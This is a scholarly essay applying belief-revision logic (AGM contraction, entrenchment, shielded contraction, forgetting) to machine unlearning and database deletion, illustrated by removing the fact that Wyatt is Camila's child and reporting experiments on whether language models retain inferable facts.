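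For privacy, we should also ask what harm a fact does if we keep it. If Wyatt's parentage is itself a secret, we should remove *f* and *c*, however certain and useful they are. What a questioner can find elsewhere also matters. If a newspaper announced the wedding, we have a reason to rank the marriage above *f* and *c*, because forgetting a published fact protects Camila very little.

AGM theory has no good way to express such harm, because it treats losing a belief as undesirable. Doyle (1991) objects in *Rational Belief Revision* that believing more is not always better. Winston Smith, in Orwell's *1984*, would be better off without some of what he knows, because he will be tortured if he reveals it. Someone may also be worse off knowing that their spouse is unfaithful if they lack enough evidence for a divorce. The harm in these cases falls on the believer, while in Camila's case it falls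 on the person the belief is about. In both, a smaller belief set may be better.

### Doyle's economic alternative

Doyle proposes to treat contraction as an ordinary economic choice. The reasoner considers every logically closed part of K that lacks the target and picks one that she likes at least as much as any other. If several tie, she picks any one of them. Doyle, like Rott, objects to intersecting the tied options because this loses beliefs the reasoner could have kept.

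Doyle's contractions always satisfy closure, success and inclusion, but they can violate the other AGM postulates. For example, a reasoner who prefers to be rid of some belief may drop it when asked to remove something she never believed, which violates vacuity. If she always prefers larger belief sets, she chooses a single remainder, as in maxichoice contraction.

Comparing whole belief states also avoids a fault in rankings of single beliefs. Bernhard Nebel proposed comparing sets of beliefs by their highest-ranked members, ignoring the beliefs they share. Doyle imagines a reasoner with 1,001 beliefs of almost equal value who must give up either the highest-ranked one or the other thousand. Nebel's method would give up the thousand.

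The family's ranks show the same effect on a small scale. Safe contraction gives up *f* and *c* to keep the marriage, because each ranks below it. If we instead add up the ranks of what is lost, *f* and *c* total 1.1 and the marriage only 0.8, so we should give up the marriage. The sum is misleading here because it counts Xavier's fatherhood twice. If *f* and *c* were unrelated facts, the sum would be a fair objection to safe contraction.

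Doyle also objects that entrenchment requires a complete ranking of beliefs. People may prefer one belief to another because it is more specific, more probable, more recent or longer held, or because it comes from a better authority. Each of these criteria leaves some pairs of beliefs unranked, and the criteria often conflict.

Combining them is harder than it looks. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions when there are more than two options and each voter ranks them all. Doyle and Michael Wellman extended this to criteria that rank only some of the options. No method of combining them can do all of the following:

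- produce a transitive overall ranking whatever the criteria are
- prefer one option to another if some criterion does and none prefers the opposite
- rank two options only by how the criteria rank those two
- prevent any single criterion from always prevailing
- compare any two options that some criterion compares

A majority vote works when there are only two options. The family has two minimal removals, so a company could compare them on harm, usefulness and confidence, and choose the one that does better on at least two of the three. But most of the targets in Wu and colleagues' fictitious families had more than two minimal removals.

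One option is to put the criteria in a fixed order and use each only to break ties left by the earlier ones. Doyle finds such schemes inflexible and expects them to need constant manual adjustment. For removal requests, though, letting one criterion prevail seems quite reasonable. A company that always considers harm first will sometimes lose useful facts, but it can explain its choice to Camila.

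### Stores without "or"

The entrenchment rule needs a rank for "*p* or *q*", but many practical languages cannot express that sentence, including Horn logic and most of the description logics that engineers use to write ontologies. A plain list of facts cannot express it either.

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, in *A Generalisation of AGM Contraction and Revision to Fragments of First-Order Logic*, replace the missing sentence "*p* or *q*" with sentences the language can express that entail it. A belief *q* then survives the removal of *p* if some expressible sentence entails "*p* or *q*" and ranks strictly above *p*. Equivalently, *q* survives if the set of all beliefs ranked strictly above *p*, which they call a *cut*, entails "*p* or *q*" in full first-order logic. They prove that the resulting contractions satisfy all the AGM postulates except recovery.

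This rule is very destructive, however, when applied to plain facts. Under rules like the family's, a set of facts entails "*t* or *h*" only if it entails *t* or entails *h*. (As before, a world in which only the derivable facts are true satisfies every rule.) By dominance, nothing can outrank what it entails, so the marriage survives only if it outranks the target.

In the example, it does not. Since *m* has rank 0.9 and entails *t*, *t* must rank at 0.9 or higher, and none of the four supports ranks above *t*. Removing *t* therefore empties the store, including the marriage that safe contraction kept. If the store also contained Camila's birthplace, with a rank of 0.7, that would be removed too, although it has nothing to do with Wyatt.

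Allowing "or" back into the language does not help if the ranks come only from the facts. Mary-Anne Williams adapted entrenchment to belief bases as *ensconcement*, which ranks only the members of the base. The ranking must not place a belief below a set of others that entail it. *Weak-Ensconcement for Shielded Base Contraction* (Mercado, Grimaldi and Rodriguez, 2023) defines the removal operation using a cut. A belief is in the cut if it and everything ranked at least as high do not jointly entail the target. A belief survives if the cut entails "the target or this belief". In the family example, each belief grouped with everything ranked at least as high includes *m* or *t*, so the cut is empty and again nothing survives.

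A list of ranked facts doesn't record whether "*t* or *h*" is more secure than *t*. Someone with a full entrenchment ranking can say that it is, because she has separate grounds for believing in the marriage. Safe contraction doesn't need this information, because it compares only facts in the same kernel and keeps the birthplace. This makes it the better method for stores of facts, even though it sometimes removes facts unnecessarily.

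### Severe withdrawal

Rott and Pagnucco defend the more drastic rule for belief sets as well. A belief survives their *severe withdrawal* only if it outranks the target:

*q* ∈ K ÷ *p* if and only if *q* ∈ K and either *p* < *q* or *p* ∈ Cn(∅)

The argument for severe withdrawal rests on a principle of fair treatment: if a reasoner holds one thing in equal or higher regard than another, she should treat it no worse. AGM contraction applies this principle only to worlds in which the target is false. Severe withdrawal applies it to every world, so it also admits the worlds in the nearer rings. Isaac Levi derived the same operation from his theory of informational value.

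Severe withdrawal doesn't satisfy recovery. It gives the right answer in the Cleopatra example even if the reader finds one child more plausible than none, a case in which ring withdrawal fails. It also leads to the same revisions as the corresponding AGM contraction.

Its defect is a property called *expulsiveness*. Of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one cannot be removed without also removing the other. This follows because the ranking is complete. One of the two beliefs must rank no higher than the other, so it is lost when the other is removed.

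The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. If she is surer about the play, she can give up the belief about the car and keep the one about the play. But if she gives up the belief about the play, she must also give up the one about the car. If the two beliefs are equally entrenched, she can't give up either without giving up the other. Rott and Pagnucco call this a "bitter pill" that they have to swallow because of the principles they accept.

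This operation would be intolerable for a company that handles removal requests, because the damage would depend on how entrenched the target is, not on what is connected to it. Removing the most entrenched fact would also remove every other fact. Logicians still study the operation, and *Suspending Judgement* (Baltag, Fiutek and Smets, 2026) gives complete axioms for a version in which a group of agents suspends a belief together.

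### Supports that nobody would give up

Every method so far assumes that it can remove at least one supporting belief, but a target may follow entirely from knowledge that nobody wants a system to forget, such as arithmetic, the laws of chemistry or a widely reported marriage. Mercado and colleagues give the example of a robot that believes it must not injure human beings and that Alex is a human. A user tells it to attack Alex. To comply, the robot would have to stop believing that it must not hurt Alex, which would mean giving up one of those two beliefs when it should keep both.

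Fermé and Hansson introduced *shielded contraction* for such cases in 2001. The reasoner has a set R of *retractable* sentences, which she is willing to give up. If the target is in R, she contracts as usual; otherwise she changes nothing. In *Shielded base contraction* (2018), Garapa, Fermé and Reis extend the method to belief bases. They mention databases, where a programmer may want to protect certain constraints from removal, and systems of norms in which some norms are permanent.

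It would make little sense to protect a sentence but not its consequences, since the sentence would have to go whenever one of them went. Two conditions on R prevent this:

- If *p* is not retractable, then nothing that *p* entails is retractable.
- If neither *p* nor *q* is retractable, then "*p* and *q*" is not retractable either.

Garapa and colleagues show that if logical truths are also protected, the protected sentences form a logically closed set, so whatever they jointly entail is protected too. In the family example, a company that protects both the marriage and Xavier's fatherhood cannot remove the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child. If it protects only the marriage, it can still remove that fact by dropping *m*, *f* and *c*. In general, a target is removable unless some kernel consists entirely of protected beliefs.

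Checking the request against R does not ensure that the contraction keeps every protected sentence. Suppose the company protects the marriage, correctly finds that *t* is retractable, and then runs a contraction that happens to drop *h* and keep *f* and *c*. The protected fact is gone even though nobody asked to remove it. Garapa and colleagues therefore also require the contraction to leave every protected sentence in place, or at least derivable, when it removes a retractable one.

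An entrenchment ranking can do both jobs if we give up maximality, so that other sentences can share the top rank with the logical truths. The reasoner refuses to remove anything at that rank. If the marriage and Xavier's fatherhood are both at the top, then so is their conjunction, by conjunctiveness, and so is *t*, by dominance.

### Refuse, give something up, or leave the target inferable

Shielded contraction violates the success postulate, but its relation to AGM theory is less hostile than this suggests. As Garapa and colleagues note, AGM theory was never meant to force beliefs out of an unwilling reasoner. It assumes that she has already decided what to remove, and shielded contraction makes that decision explicit. With a removal request, however, the person who wants the fact gone is usually not the one who would lose the supports. When protected beliefs entail the target, the company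 has to do one of three things:

- refuse the request and keep everything
- withdraw protection from some support and lose knowledge that it values
- delete the target and accept that it remains inferable

The danger of the third option is that the company will report it as a removal, like the clerk who checks only the list. After a refusal, Camila at least knows that the system can still reveal who her child is.

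The best option depends on how much the system contributes to the inference. If the birth and the marriage are both in public registers, a neighbor can look them up and draw the conclusion in one step. Removing both facts from the system would make it somewhat less useful to its other users and help Camila very little. In that case, it seems acceptable to delete the target and tell her plainly that it still follows from public records.

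The case is different when every premise is public but the inference is hard. A dangerous synthesis may follow from textbook chemistry, yet few people could work it out. The system's ability to combine the premises is then a large part of the harm, so keeping them all would defeat the purpose of the request. The shield should cover the general laws that thousands of other answers depend on, and the most specialized facts in each kernel should be removed, even if they are true, published and occasionally useful to an honest chemist.

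## Rival standards: removed for which reasoner, and compared with what?

Whether a removal succeeds depends partly on who does the reasoning and what the result is compared with, so a standard of removal has to specify both. If a company deletes a recipe, a good chemist may be able to rebuild it from textbooks when most people cannot. When a newspaper has already printed the recipe, no deletion can make it secret, and we can only ask whether the company's copy makes matters worse.

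### Perfect logicians and everyone else

AGM theory assumes that agents are logically omniscient, meaning that they believe everything that follows from their beliefs, as theories of this kind typically do (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024, *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*). No real agent believes all of that, but Levi reads the belief set as a list of commitments. On that reading, a company whose records name Camila as Wyatt's mother is committed to the claim that Wyatt is her child, even if no employee has ever thought about it.

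This is a sensible way to decide what the company should answer for, but some commitments are too hard for anyone to derive in practice. Suppose a bank deletes the private half of an RSA encryption key and keeps the public half. The private half follows from the public half by arithmetic, so a perfect logician would recover it at once. Anyone else would have to factor a number hundreds of digits long, and for a long enough key nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. The bank has therefore removed the key for practical purposes, even though it has not done so under the success postulate.

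Language models are far from logically perfect. Hase and colleagues trained a small one from scratch on 204 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of artificial text about a hypothetical world. The model memorized more than 90% of that world's 100,000 facts. The text also contained sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and sentences stating that another sentence was true or false. In one test, they taught the model that a woman had studied at San Salvador University. It learned to complete that sentence correctly, but this learning did not extend to the longer sentence stating that the first was true. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that larger models have logical skills that theirs lacked.

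A model can also contradict itself, for example by answering two versions of a question differently. In classical logic a contradiction entails every target, so no removal can succeed until someone resolves the contradiction. The four family rules avoid this problem because they do not contain "not". Conflicting facts about Xavier's birthplace therefore yield no conclusions about Wyatt.

For a language model, "still entailed" could mean that the model can derive the target when asked, that a user can derive it from the model's answers to other questions, or that a better-equipped adversary can derive it, perhaps with access to the parameters. The model's own ability to derive the target is a poor guide to whether others can. A model too weak to combine the marriage with Xavier's fatherhood may still state both facts to a user, who can easily combine them or pass them to a stronger model.

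We can add the reasoner to the definition of deep unlearning. Let X be the retained facts, I the facts that the reasoner already has, and R the rules it can apply. The target *t* is removed for that reasoner if *t* ∉ Ω(X ∪ I, R). Enlarging I or R never takes a conclusion away, so a removal that works against a strong reasoner also works against a weaker one. But if the reasoner already has *t*, no removal can succeed.

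Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, therefore propose limiting how much a system changes an adversary's beliefs, rather than how sure the adversary ends up. Let π be the probability a neighbor gives to *t* before consulting the system, and π′ the probability afterward. A neighbor who was already 90% sure of *t* may remain so, but the system should not raise another neighbor's probability from 5% to 90%.

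Such a guarantee covers only the rules the system's designers have thought of. Chakraborty and colleagues bound the total leakage by the leakage through these rules plus a remainder they call *slack*. A deletion mechanism can control leakage through known rules, but the designers can only estimate the slack or report it as a remaining risk. Nobody has a complete list of the rules a language model's users might apply, so for a model the slack could be most of the risk.

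An adversary may also learn something from the deletion itself. In their example, a company records the team, job title, level, manager and salary band of five employees, and must delete one person's salary band. Suppose team and title predict salary only in the higher bands. If the company also deletes this person's team and title to block the inference, anyone who notices the gaps can conclude that the salary was probably in a higher band. A language model that discusses Camila's job and marriage freely but refuses every question about children could reveal the deleted fact in the same way.

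### Does a language model have beliefs to remove?

Hase and colleagues doubt that we can take this for granted. They study model editing, in which engineers usually replace one fact in a model with another, but several of the problems they raise also apply to removal.

A language model learns from the writings of many people, and may be simulating these authors instead of holding views of its own. There might then be no single belief to remove. A model that has stopped naming Wyatt in one kind of conversation could name him again when the context suggests a different speaker. A model may instead be more like a database, which stores whatever people put into it and isn't designed to be consistent. In that case, its developers would be responsible for any contradictions.

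Even a model with beliefs of its own may be unable to revise them. It learned to predict the next word in a fixed body of text, which never required it to change a belief. There is no obvious reason why a few more steps of similar training should make it adjust related beliefs sensibly. It is also unclear whether a model's confidence is the probability it gives an answer or the confidence it states. A model could give the answer "Wyatt" a probability of 80%, or it could almost always answer "Wyatt, I am 80% sure". Adjusting the probability may leave the stated confidence unchanged.

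These doubts do not show that models have no beliefs. Chatbots are trained further to give truthful and consistent answers. Hase and colleagues accept that this training could give chatbots beliefs of their own, but think it is unknown how far it does.

Their experiment does show how poorly one model adjusted related beliefs. In the artificial world, a person's likely occupation depended on where they had studied. The researchers edited the model's beliefs about facts such as where a person had studied, then compared its answers with those of an ideal reasoner that updated its beliefs by the laws of probability. The model learned nearly all the new facts, but when a new fact should also have changed the answer to a related question, such as the person's occupation, it gave the right new answer only 1% of the time.

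The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the researchers gave the ideal reasoner the dependencies between facts, while the model had to infer them from text that also stated people's occupations directly. In belief-base terms, the model behaved as if it held the occupation as a separate belief rather than one derived from the education. Removing the ground for a belief from a model therefore may not remove the belief.

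*Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2025) defines a model's beliefs as whatever it treats as true. It distinguishes explicit beliefs, which come directly from the training data, from implicit beliefs, which the model forms by combining information. This is close to the distinction between a belief base and its consequences.

When a model answered a question wrongly, researchers had it state the claim its answer rested on. A model that says swallows have gills, for instance, might rely on the false belief that swallows are fish. The researchers then used gradient ascent to suppress the false statement and ordinary training to strengthen the statement behind the correct answer. Accuracy on new questions rose by up to 9.6 percentage points. On one question set, training the models directly on right and wrong answers lowered accuracy on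 new questions for all three models.

This is decent evidence that the statements work somewhat like premises, but it does not resolve the worry about simulated authors, because a simulated author would need premises too.

For most removal requests, we don't have to settle whether models have beliefs. A diary has no beliefs, but it can still reveal who Wyatt's mother is. Camila wants nobody to be able to get that fact from the model, and we can test for that directly. If models simulate many speakers, we should ask the question in many contexts, because failing to get the fact in one may tell us little about the others.

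### Support that falls short of proof

The rule *h* ∧ *f* → *t* fails if Camila is Wyatt's stepmother. Such a rule is *defeasible*, meaning it supports its conclusion only if nothing else counts against it. Outside the simplified example, the marriage and the fatherhood are strong evidence for *t*, but they do not entail it.

Similarly, three other employees in the salary records have the same team and title as the person whose salary band the company has to delete. Two are in band B4 and one is in B5, so team and title suggest that person's band but don't determine it.

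We then have to decide how much evidence may remain. Suppose that 85% of children whose father is married are also his wife's children. Then anyone who knows *h* and *f* can be 85% sure of *t*. If we require only that *t* can't be proved, both facts may stay, but Camila would hardly consider *t* removed. If we want strangers to be less than 50% sure of *t*, we have to remove at least one of them.

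Weak clues add up, so applying a limit to each clue separately is not enough. Suppose a stranger starts out 1% sure that Wyatt is Camila's child, or odds of 1 to 99. The system retains three independent clues, each five times as likely if Wyatt is her child as if he is not. One clue raises the odds to 5 to 99, or just under 5%. All three raise them to 125 to 99, or about 56%. Chakraborty and colleagues criticize systems that treat every dependency as either certain or absent. Treating weak dependencies as certain leads to too many deletions, while ignoring them misses combinations like this one.

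Defeasible rules also cause trouble for kernel-based methods, which rely on the fact that adding a premise never destroys a proof. Under defeasible rules, adding evidence can weaken a conclusion. Suppose the store also records an earlier marriage of Xavier's, which makes it less certain that Wyatt is Camila's child. If the company deletes that record at the request of Xavier's former wife, the remaining facts support *t* more strongly, and Camila's secret becomes easier to guess even though the deletion had nothing to do with her.

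New data can also raise or lower the risk, so Chakraborty and colleagues suggest treating erasure as a property the system has to maintain, not a one-time operation.

For most rules, nobody knows the right probabilities. Hase and colleagues give the example of a newly discovered species that we learn is a vertebrate. Experts may reasonably disagree about how likely it is to be venomous, and there is no agreed way to combine their estimates. Some researchers therefore use a language model to assess how strongly the retained facts support the target.

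### The model that never saw the record

AGM contraction and deep unlearning do not compare the result with anything. The target must not follow from what remains, whatever the system would have known otherwise. Most research on machine unlearning instead compares the altered model with one retrained without the forget set. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, S the forget set and U the unlearning method. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual definition, which requires for every set R of possible models that

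Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

and that the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Exact unlearning is the case in which ε and δ are both 0, and small positive values allow small differences.

Suppose each of the five family facts appears in its own document, and S contains only the document that states *t*. The retrained model is still trained on the document stating that Wyatt's mother is Camila. If it can infer from this that Wyatt is her child, the unlearned model should be able to as well. By this standard, deleting *t* alone can be a complete success.

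Triantafillou and colleagues explain the point with a *memorization score*, which is the probability that a model gets an example right if the example was in its training data, minus the probability if it was not. Suppose the model names Camila's child correctly 95% of the time with the document and 90% without it. The score is then only 5 percentage points, and a method can leave the model almost unchanged. If the model would have been right only 2% of the time without the document, the method has to change the model's answer.

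Deep unlearning can also fail the retraining standard. A model that has lost *m* as well as *t* no longer matches the retrained model, which can still name Wyatt's mother. If the retrained model names her correctly with probability 0.95 and the deeply unlearned model does so with probability 0.02, then with δ at 0, e^ε must be at least 0.95/0.02. This means ε must be at least about 3.9, which is a very weak guarantee.

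Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different tasks. The first, which they call *untraining*, removes the influence of particular records, and the right comparison is A(D \ S). They would reserve *unlearning* for removing a whole concept or behavior, of which the forget set contains only some examples. The right comparison is then A(D \ S_full), where S_full contains every record in D that expresses the concept.

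The paper illustrates this with a model trained on a set of shapes that includes many circles but few stars. After untraining on two circles and a star, the model no longer gets the star right, but it still gets the two circles right because it has learned about circles from the other circles. After unlearning circles and stars, it gets neither shape right.

After gradient ascent or NPO, a model may stop producing the target sentence but still produce a paraphrase. This is a failure if the engineers wanted to remove the fact, but perhaps not if they only wanted to undo the effect of one document. The right test also depends on the task. A *membership inference attack* tries to detect whether a given record was in the training data. The attack might fail to detect any record in the forget set even though the model retains knowledge of the subject from other records.

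For a fact with supports, however, unlearning in this narrower sense leaves open the main question of whether S_full should contain only documents that state *t* or also those that state *m*, and whether it should include the wedding announcement. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a few examples do not determine the concept, and that specifying everything that belongs in S_full may be impossible in practice.

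Suppose S_full includes every document that calls Wyatt Camila's child or Camila his mother. The retrained model could still infer that Camila is Wyatt's mother from the marriage and Xavier's fatherhood, either during training or when someone asks. To prevent this, we would have to choose S_full so that removing it breaks every kernel, which is the problem of choosing an incision, applied to training documents.

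### The store before the record was added

Databases usually record when each entry was made, which allows another comparison. Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues (2025) propose in *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* that after a deletion, the database's dependencies should allow no more inferences about the deleted value than they did when the value was first entered.

In one example, a company's database contains the rule that anyone who lives in Irvine has the area code 714 or 949. Someone enters Alice's area code, 949, and later her city, Irvine. If the company deletes only the area code, the city still narrows it down to two possibilities. Nobody could have inferred this before the area code was entered, so the company must delete the city too. If the city had been entered first, the same inference would already have been possible, and the company could keep the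 city.

More formally, let dep(*x* | D) be the set of dependencies in a database D that bear on the entry *x*, directly or through other entries, counting only those whose entries are all filled in. If the deleted value is put back into the database after the erasure, every dependency that then bears on *x* must already have existed when *x* was first entered.

Camila's protection therefore depends on the order in which the company recorded the family facts. If it entered *t* first, all the supporting facts came later, and it has to remove the same facts as in deep unlearning. If it entered *t* last, it may delete *t* alone, although *t* still follows from *m* in one step. If the marriage and Xavier's fatherhood were already on file when a clerk entered *t* and then *m* from a form Camila had filled in, the company has to delete *t* and *m* but may keep *h*, *f* and *c*, from which *t* still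 follows.

This standard is stricter than deep unlearning in one respect, because it covers dependencies in both directions. Deep unlearning lets the company keep the fact that Rosa, Camila's mother, is Wyatt's grandmother. If the company recorded that fact after *t*, the pre-insertion standard requires it to delete either that fact or the fact that Rosa is Camila's mother.

Finding the smallest set of extra deletions is again NP-hard, but Chakraborty and colleagues found that few were needed on average in tests on five datasets. The company also has to know where its information came from. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) points out that the company must track how it uses each person's data, and that users can create dependencies it cannot track.

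The pre-insertion standard holds a company responsible for what it added by storing a fact, which seems fair. But it does not guarantee secrecy, and it is odd that Camila's privacy depends on which form a clerk processed first. She can partly reduce this problem by also asking the company to delete *m* and the other supporting facts about her.

The standard is hard to apply to a language model because its training documents are usually shuffled, so what came before a particular document hardly matters. The standard makes more sense when a company trains a finished model further on company records, because the company can keep the earlier version for comparison.

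### Forgetting a word

Logicians also study a kind of forgetting that removes a term from the language instead of a sentence from the beliefs. Becker, Kern-Isberner and colleagues (2021), in *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States*, trace it back to George Boole in 1854. Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter extended it to first-order logic in 1994, and in 2017 Delgrande gave a general definition that covers many versions. To forget an elementary sentence *p* in a formula φ, we replace *p* with "true" (⊤), then with "false" (⊥), and join the two results with "or":

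forget(φ, *p*) = φ[*p*/⊤] ∨ φ[*p*/⊥]

For example, let *g* be "Wyatt's grandmother is Rosa", and let φ be (*m* → *t*) ∧ (*t* → *g*). To forget *t*, we calculate:

- φ[*t*/⊤] is equivalent to *g*, and φ[*t*/⊥] is equivalent to ¬*m*.
- The result is ¬*m* ∨ *g*, which is the same as *m* → *g*.

The formula no longer mentions *t*, but it preserves the connection that ran through *t*.

Delgrande defines the result of forgetting as everything that follows from the original beliefs and does not mention the forgotten terms. Baader and Wassermann (2024), in *Contractions Based on Optimal Repairs*, treat contraction and forgetting as two cases of one general problem, in which a request determines which results are acceptable. A result is acceptable for contraction if it does not entail the target, and for forgetting if it does not mention the terms. They prove that Delgrande's definition gives the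 best acceptable result for forgetting, from which all the others follow. Forgetting therefore does not need a selection function or an entrenchment ranking.

To apply the formula to the family, let φ be the conjunction of the five facts and the four rules, so that the rules are now ordinary beliefs that we can lose:

- φ[*t*/⊤] is equivalent to *m* ∧ *h* ∧ *f* ∧ *c*, and φ[*t*/⊥] is a contradiction.
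- The result is *m* ∧ *h* ∧ *f* ∧ *c*.

This removes the target and the three rules that mention it, but keeps every supporting fact. The system no longer contains the information that a mother's son is her child, but anyone who knows this can derive *t* immediately. Forgetting the sentence *t* therefore protects Camila no better than deleting it from a list.

Forgetting a name works better. If we forget every elementary sentence that mentions Wyatt, only the marriage remains. If we forget every one that mentions Camila, only *f* and *c* remain. These two results happen to be the two remainders of the family base. But in a larger store, forgetting Camila would also remove her job, her birthplace and everything else about her. That might suit someone who wants a system to know nothing about her, but it removes too much for someone who wants to hide one fact.

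Forgetting words and giving up sentences follow quite different rules. Becker and colleagues took the properties that Delgrande considers right for forgetting and restated them for sentences. Under two of the restated rules, forgetting "*p* or *q*" is the same as forgetting *p* and then *q*, and if *p* entails *q*, forgetting *q* before *p* makes no difference. A third requires that a forgotten sentence no longer follows, unless it is a logical truth. The combination is disastrous:

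1. "*p* and *q*" entails *p*. So forgetting "*p* and *q*" has the same result as forgetting *p* and then "*p* and *q*".
2. This is the same as forgetting "*p*, or *p* and *q*", which is equivalent to *p*.
3. So forgetting "*p* and *q*" has the same result as forgetting *p*. By the same argument, it has the same result as forgetting *q*.
4. Forgetting any sentence therefore has the same result as forgetting any other. Since none of them may still follow, only the logical truths remain.

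Delgrande would not call contraction a kind of forgetting. Becker and colleagues find this too narrow and prefer to recognize several kinds of forgetting, but they agree that removing a term is essentially different from contraction.

Making a language model forget a name would be difficult. Many other people are called Camila, and a model that no longer used the name for this one could still describe her as Xavier's wife.

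### Which standard for which purpose

The table compares the standards on the family example.

| Standard | What has to go | Does *t* still follow by the four rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep unlearning | *t*, *m*, and either *h* or both *f* and *c* | no |
| Retraining without the document that states *t* | the influence of that document | yes |
| Pre-insertion, *t* entered first | *t*, *m*, and either *h* or both *f* and *c* | no |
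| Pre-insertion, *t* entered last | *t* | yes |
| Forgetting the sentence *t* | *t* and the rules that mention it | yes, for anyone who knows the rules |
| Forgetting the name Wyatt | *t*, *m*, *f* and *c* | no |

**Privacy.** Triantafillou and colleagues classify the deletion of a user's data as untraining. Untraining suits someone who objects to a company using a document she wrote, but not Camila, who doesn't want strangers to find out about her child. Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) note that some data regulations also require companies to prevent deleted data from being reconstructed in an intelligible form. For Camila, the system should not let an ordinary stranger infer the target, or at least should not make him surer of it than he could be without the system. The best baseline for her is therefore what a stranger could learn elsewhere, not what the company had on file on a particular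 day.

**Copyright.** Retraining is a good standard when a publisher objects to the use of a text. A model retrained without a novel may still know the plot from reviews, but not from the publisher's text. The forget set must include copies of the text on other websites, or the retrained model could still reproduce passages from them. Untraining on a few pictures is not enough for an artist who wants a model to stop imitating a style. Triantafillou and colleagues count stopping the imitation as unlearning in their narrower sense.

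Neither the retraining standard nor the pre-insertion standard offers much protection against hazardous knowledge. A model retrained without a recipe may be able to derive it from textbooks, and the pre-insertion standard allows the model to keep what it learned from those textbooks if it learned it before the recipe. A capable adversary with a strong model should not be able to derive the target, which is a version of the non-entailment standard. Triantafillou and colleagues again classify this as unlearning, but their definition works only if an identifiable set of records is responsible for the knowledge. They exclude general capabilities that arise from many different examples, and skill in chemistry may well be one.

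When unlearning is used to correct an error, we usually want the model to return to the truth. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning can do this. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false versions of some of them, for example that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. They trained a model on these passages, applied unlearning methods to remove their effect, and checked whether the model gave the original answers again.

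Gradient ascent removed the false answers well but had difficulty restoring the true ones. NPO restored them in most cases, though it did less well when the model had been unsure of the fact to begin with. Restoration was also harder when the passages contained a lot of unrelated text.

An AGM contraction would fail this test because, under the inclusion postulate, contraction cannot add a belief about where Mandela was born. The retraining standard requires the old belief to return, as in Booth and colleagues' models of belief liberation. This standard also requires the engineers to know which records caused the error. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods for removing known records failed badly when the engineers had found only some of the corrupted ones.

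If the engineers cannot find all the records, they can look for the beliefs that support the error. True premises cannot entail a falsehood, so every kernel of a false target contains at least one false belief. An incision that drops only false beliefs would correct the error without losing any truths, but someone has to know which supporting beliefs are false.

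## Tests of whether unlearned facts can be rebuilt from retained facts

Suppose engineers have made a language model forget that Wyatt is Camila's child. To test whether that fact can be rebuilt, a researcher can ask the model about Camila's marriage and about Wyatt's father, then combine the answers herself. We can call this an *outside-reasoner test*. In a *self-inference test*, she instead asks the model a question that it can answer only by combining facts.

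Camila needs the model to pass an outside-reasoner test. A good result on a self-inference test gives her little protection, because a user may be able to combine facts that the model cannot.

### An invented family network

Wu and colleagues ran an early outside-reasoner test in 2024. They invented 100 people in four generations and wrote 400 facts about these people's family relationships and 300 about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs. Forty-eight rules connected the family facts. The researchers preferred invented people because real knowledge bases have many gaps, and because it is hard to find a prompt that reliably shows whether a model holds a given real fact.

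Wu and colleagues trained four models on questions and answers about these people until the models had memorized the facts. The models were GPT2-XL and Phi-1.5, with about 1.5 billion parameters each, Llama 2, with 7 billion, and Llama 3, with 8 billion. The researchers then chose 55 family facts as targets, five for each of 11 relationships, and removed them one at a time. They used gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that start by overtraining a copy of the model on the target. The *task vector* method subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original model. *Who's Harry Potter* lowers the probability of the words that overtraining made more likely.

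After each removal they asked the model about the facts one by one. The set U contains the facts that it no longer answered correctly. They scored U with two measures, which use the minimal deep unlearning sets defined earlier:

- *Recall* is |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*|, where U\* is the minimal set that gives the highest value.
- *Accuracy* is the share of the facts outside that U\* that the model still holds.

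In the family example, suppose a method removes *t*, *m* and *f*. It has removed two of the three facts in {*t*, *m*, *h*} and three of the four in {*t*, *m*, *f*, *c*}, so its recall is the larger fraction, 3/4. The only fact outside the second set is the marriage, *h*, which the model still holds, so its accuracy is 1. The removal has failed despite these good scores, because the model still holds *h* and *c*, which together imply *t*.

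*t* still follows from the retained facts whenever recall is below 1. If it didn't, we could restore the removed facts one at a time, as in the pruning procedure, until those still missing formed a minimal set. U would then contain that whole set, so its recall would be 1. Wu and colleagues compare U with only a sample of the minimal sets, so measured recall may be slightly below 1 even when the removal succeeded. But their main threshold is 0.8, which a removal that needs ten facts can reach with two of them still in place.

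Even by this lenient standard, no method reached 0.8 on both measures. The table gives the averages for the two larger models and the three better methods.

| Model | Method | Recall with accuracy of at least 0.8 | Accuracy with recall of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | gradient ascent | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 | NPO | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 | task vector | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 | gradient ascent | 0.73 | 0.72 |
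| Llama 3 | NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 | task vector | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Who's Harry Potter did much worse, with an accuracy of at most 0.21 on any model. Even with the best result in the last column, 0.77, the model lost about 160 of its 700 facts to forget one. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss, so most of the damage came from trying to remove the supports. The damage also fell mainly on facts of the same type as the target. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

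The two larger models, both Llama models, did better than the two smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models capture the connections between facts better, so that removing one fact helps to remove the others. This may be right, but the Llama models also differ from the other two in design and training data, and four models are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size.

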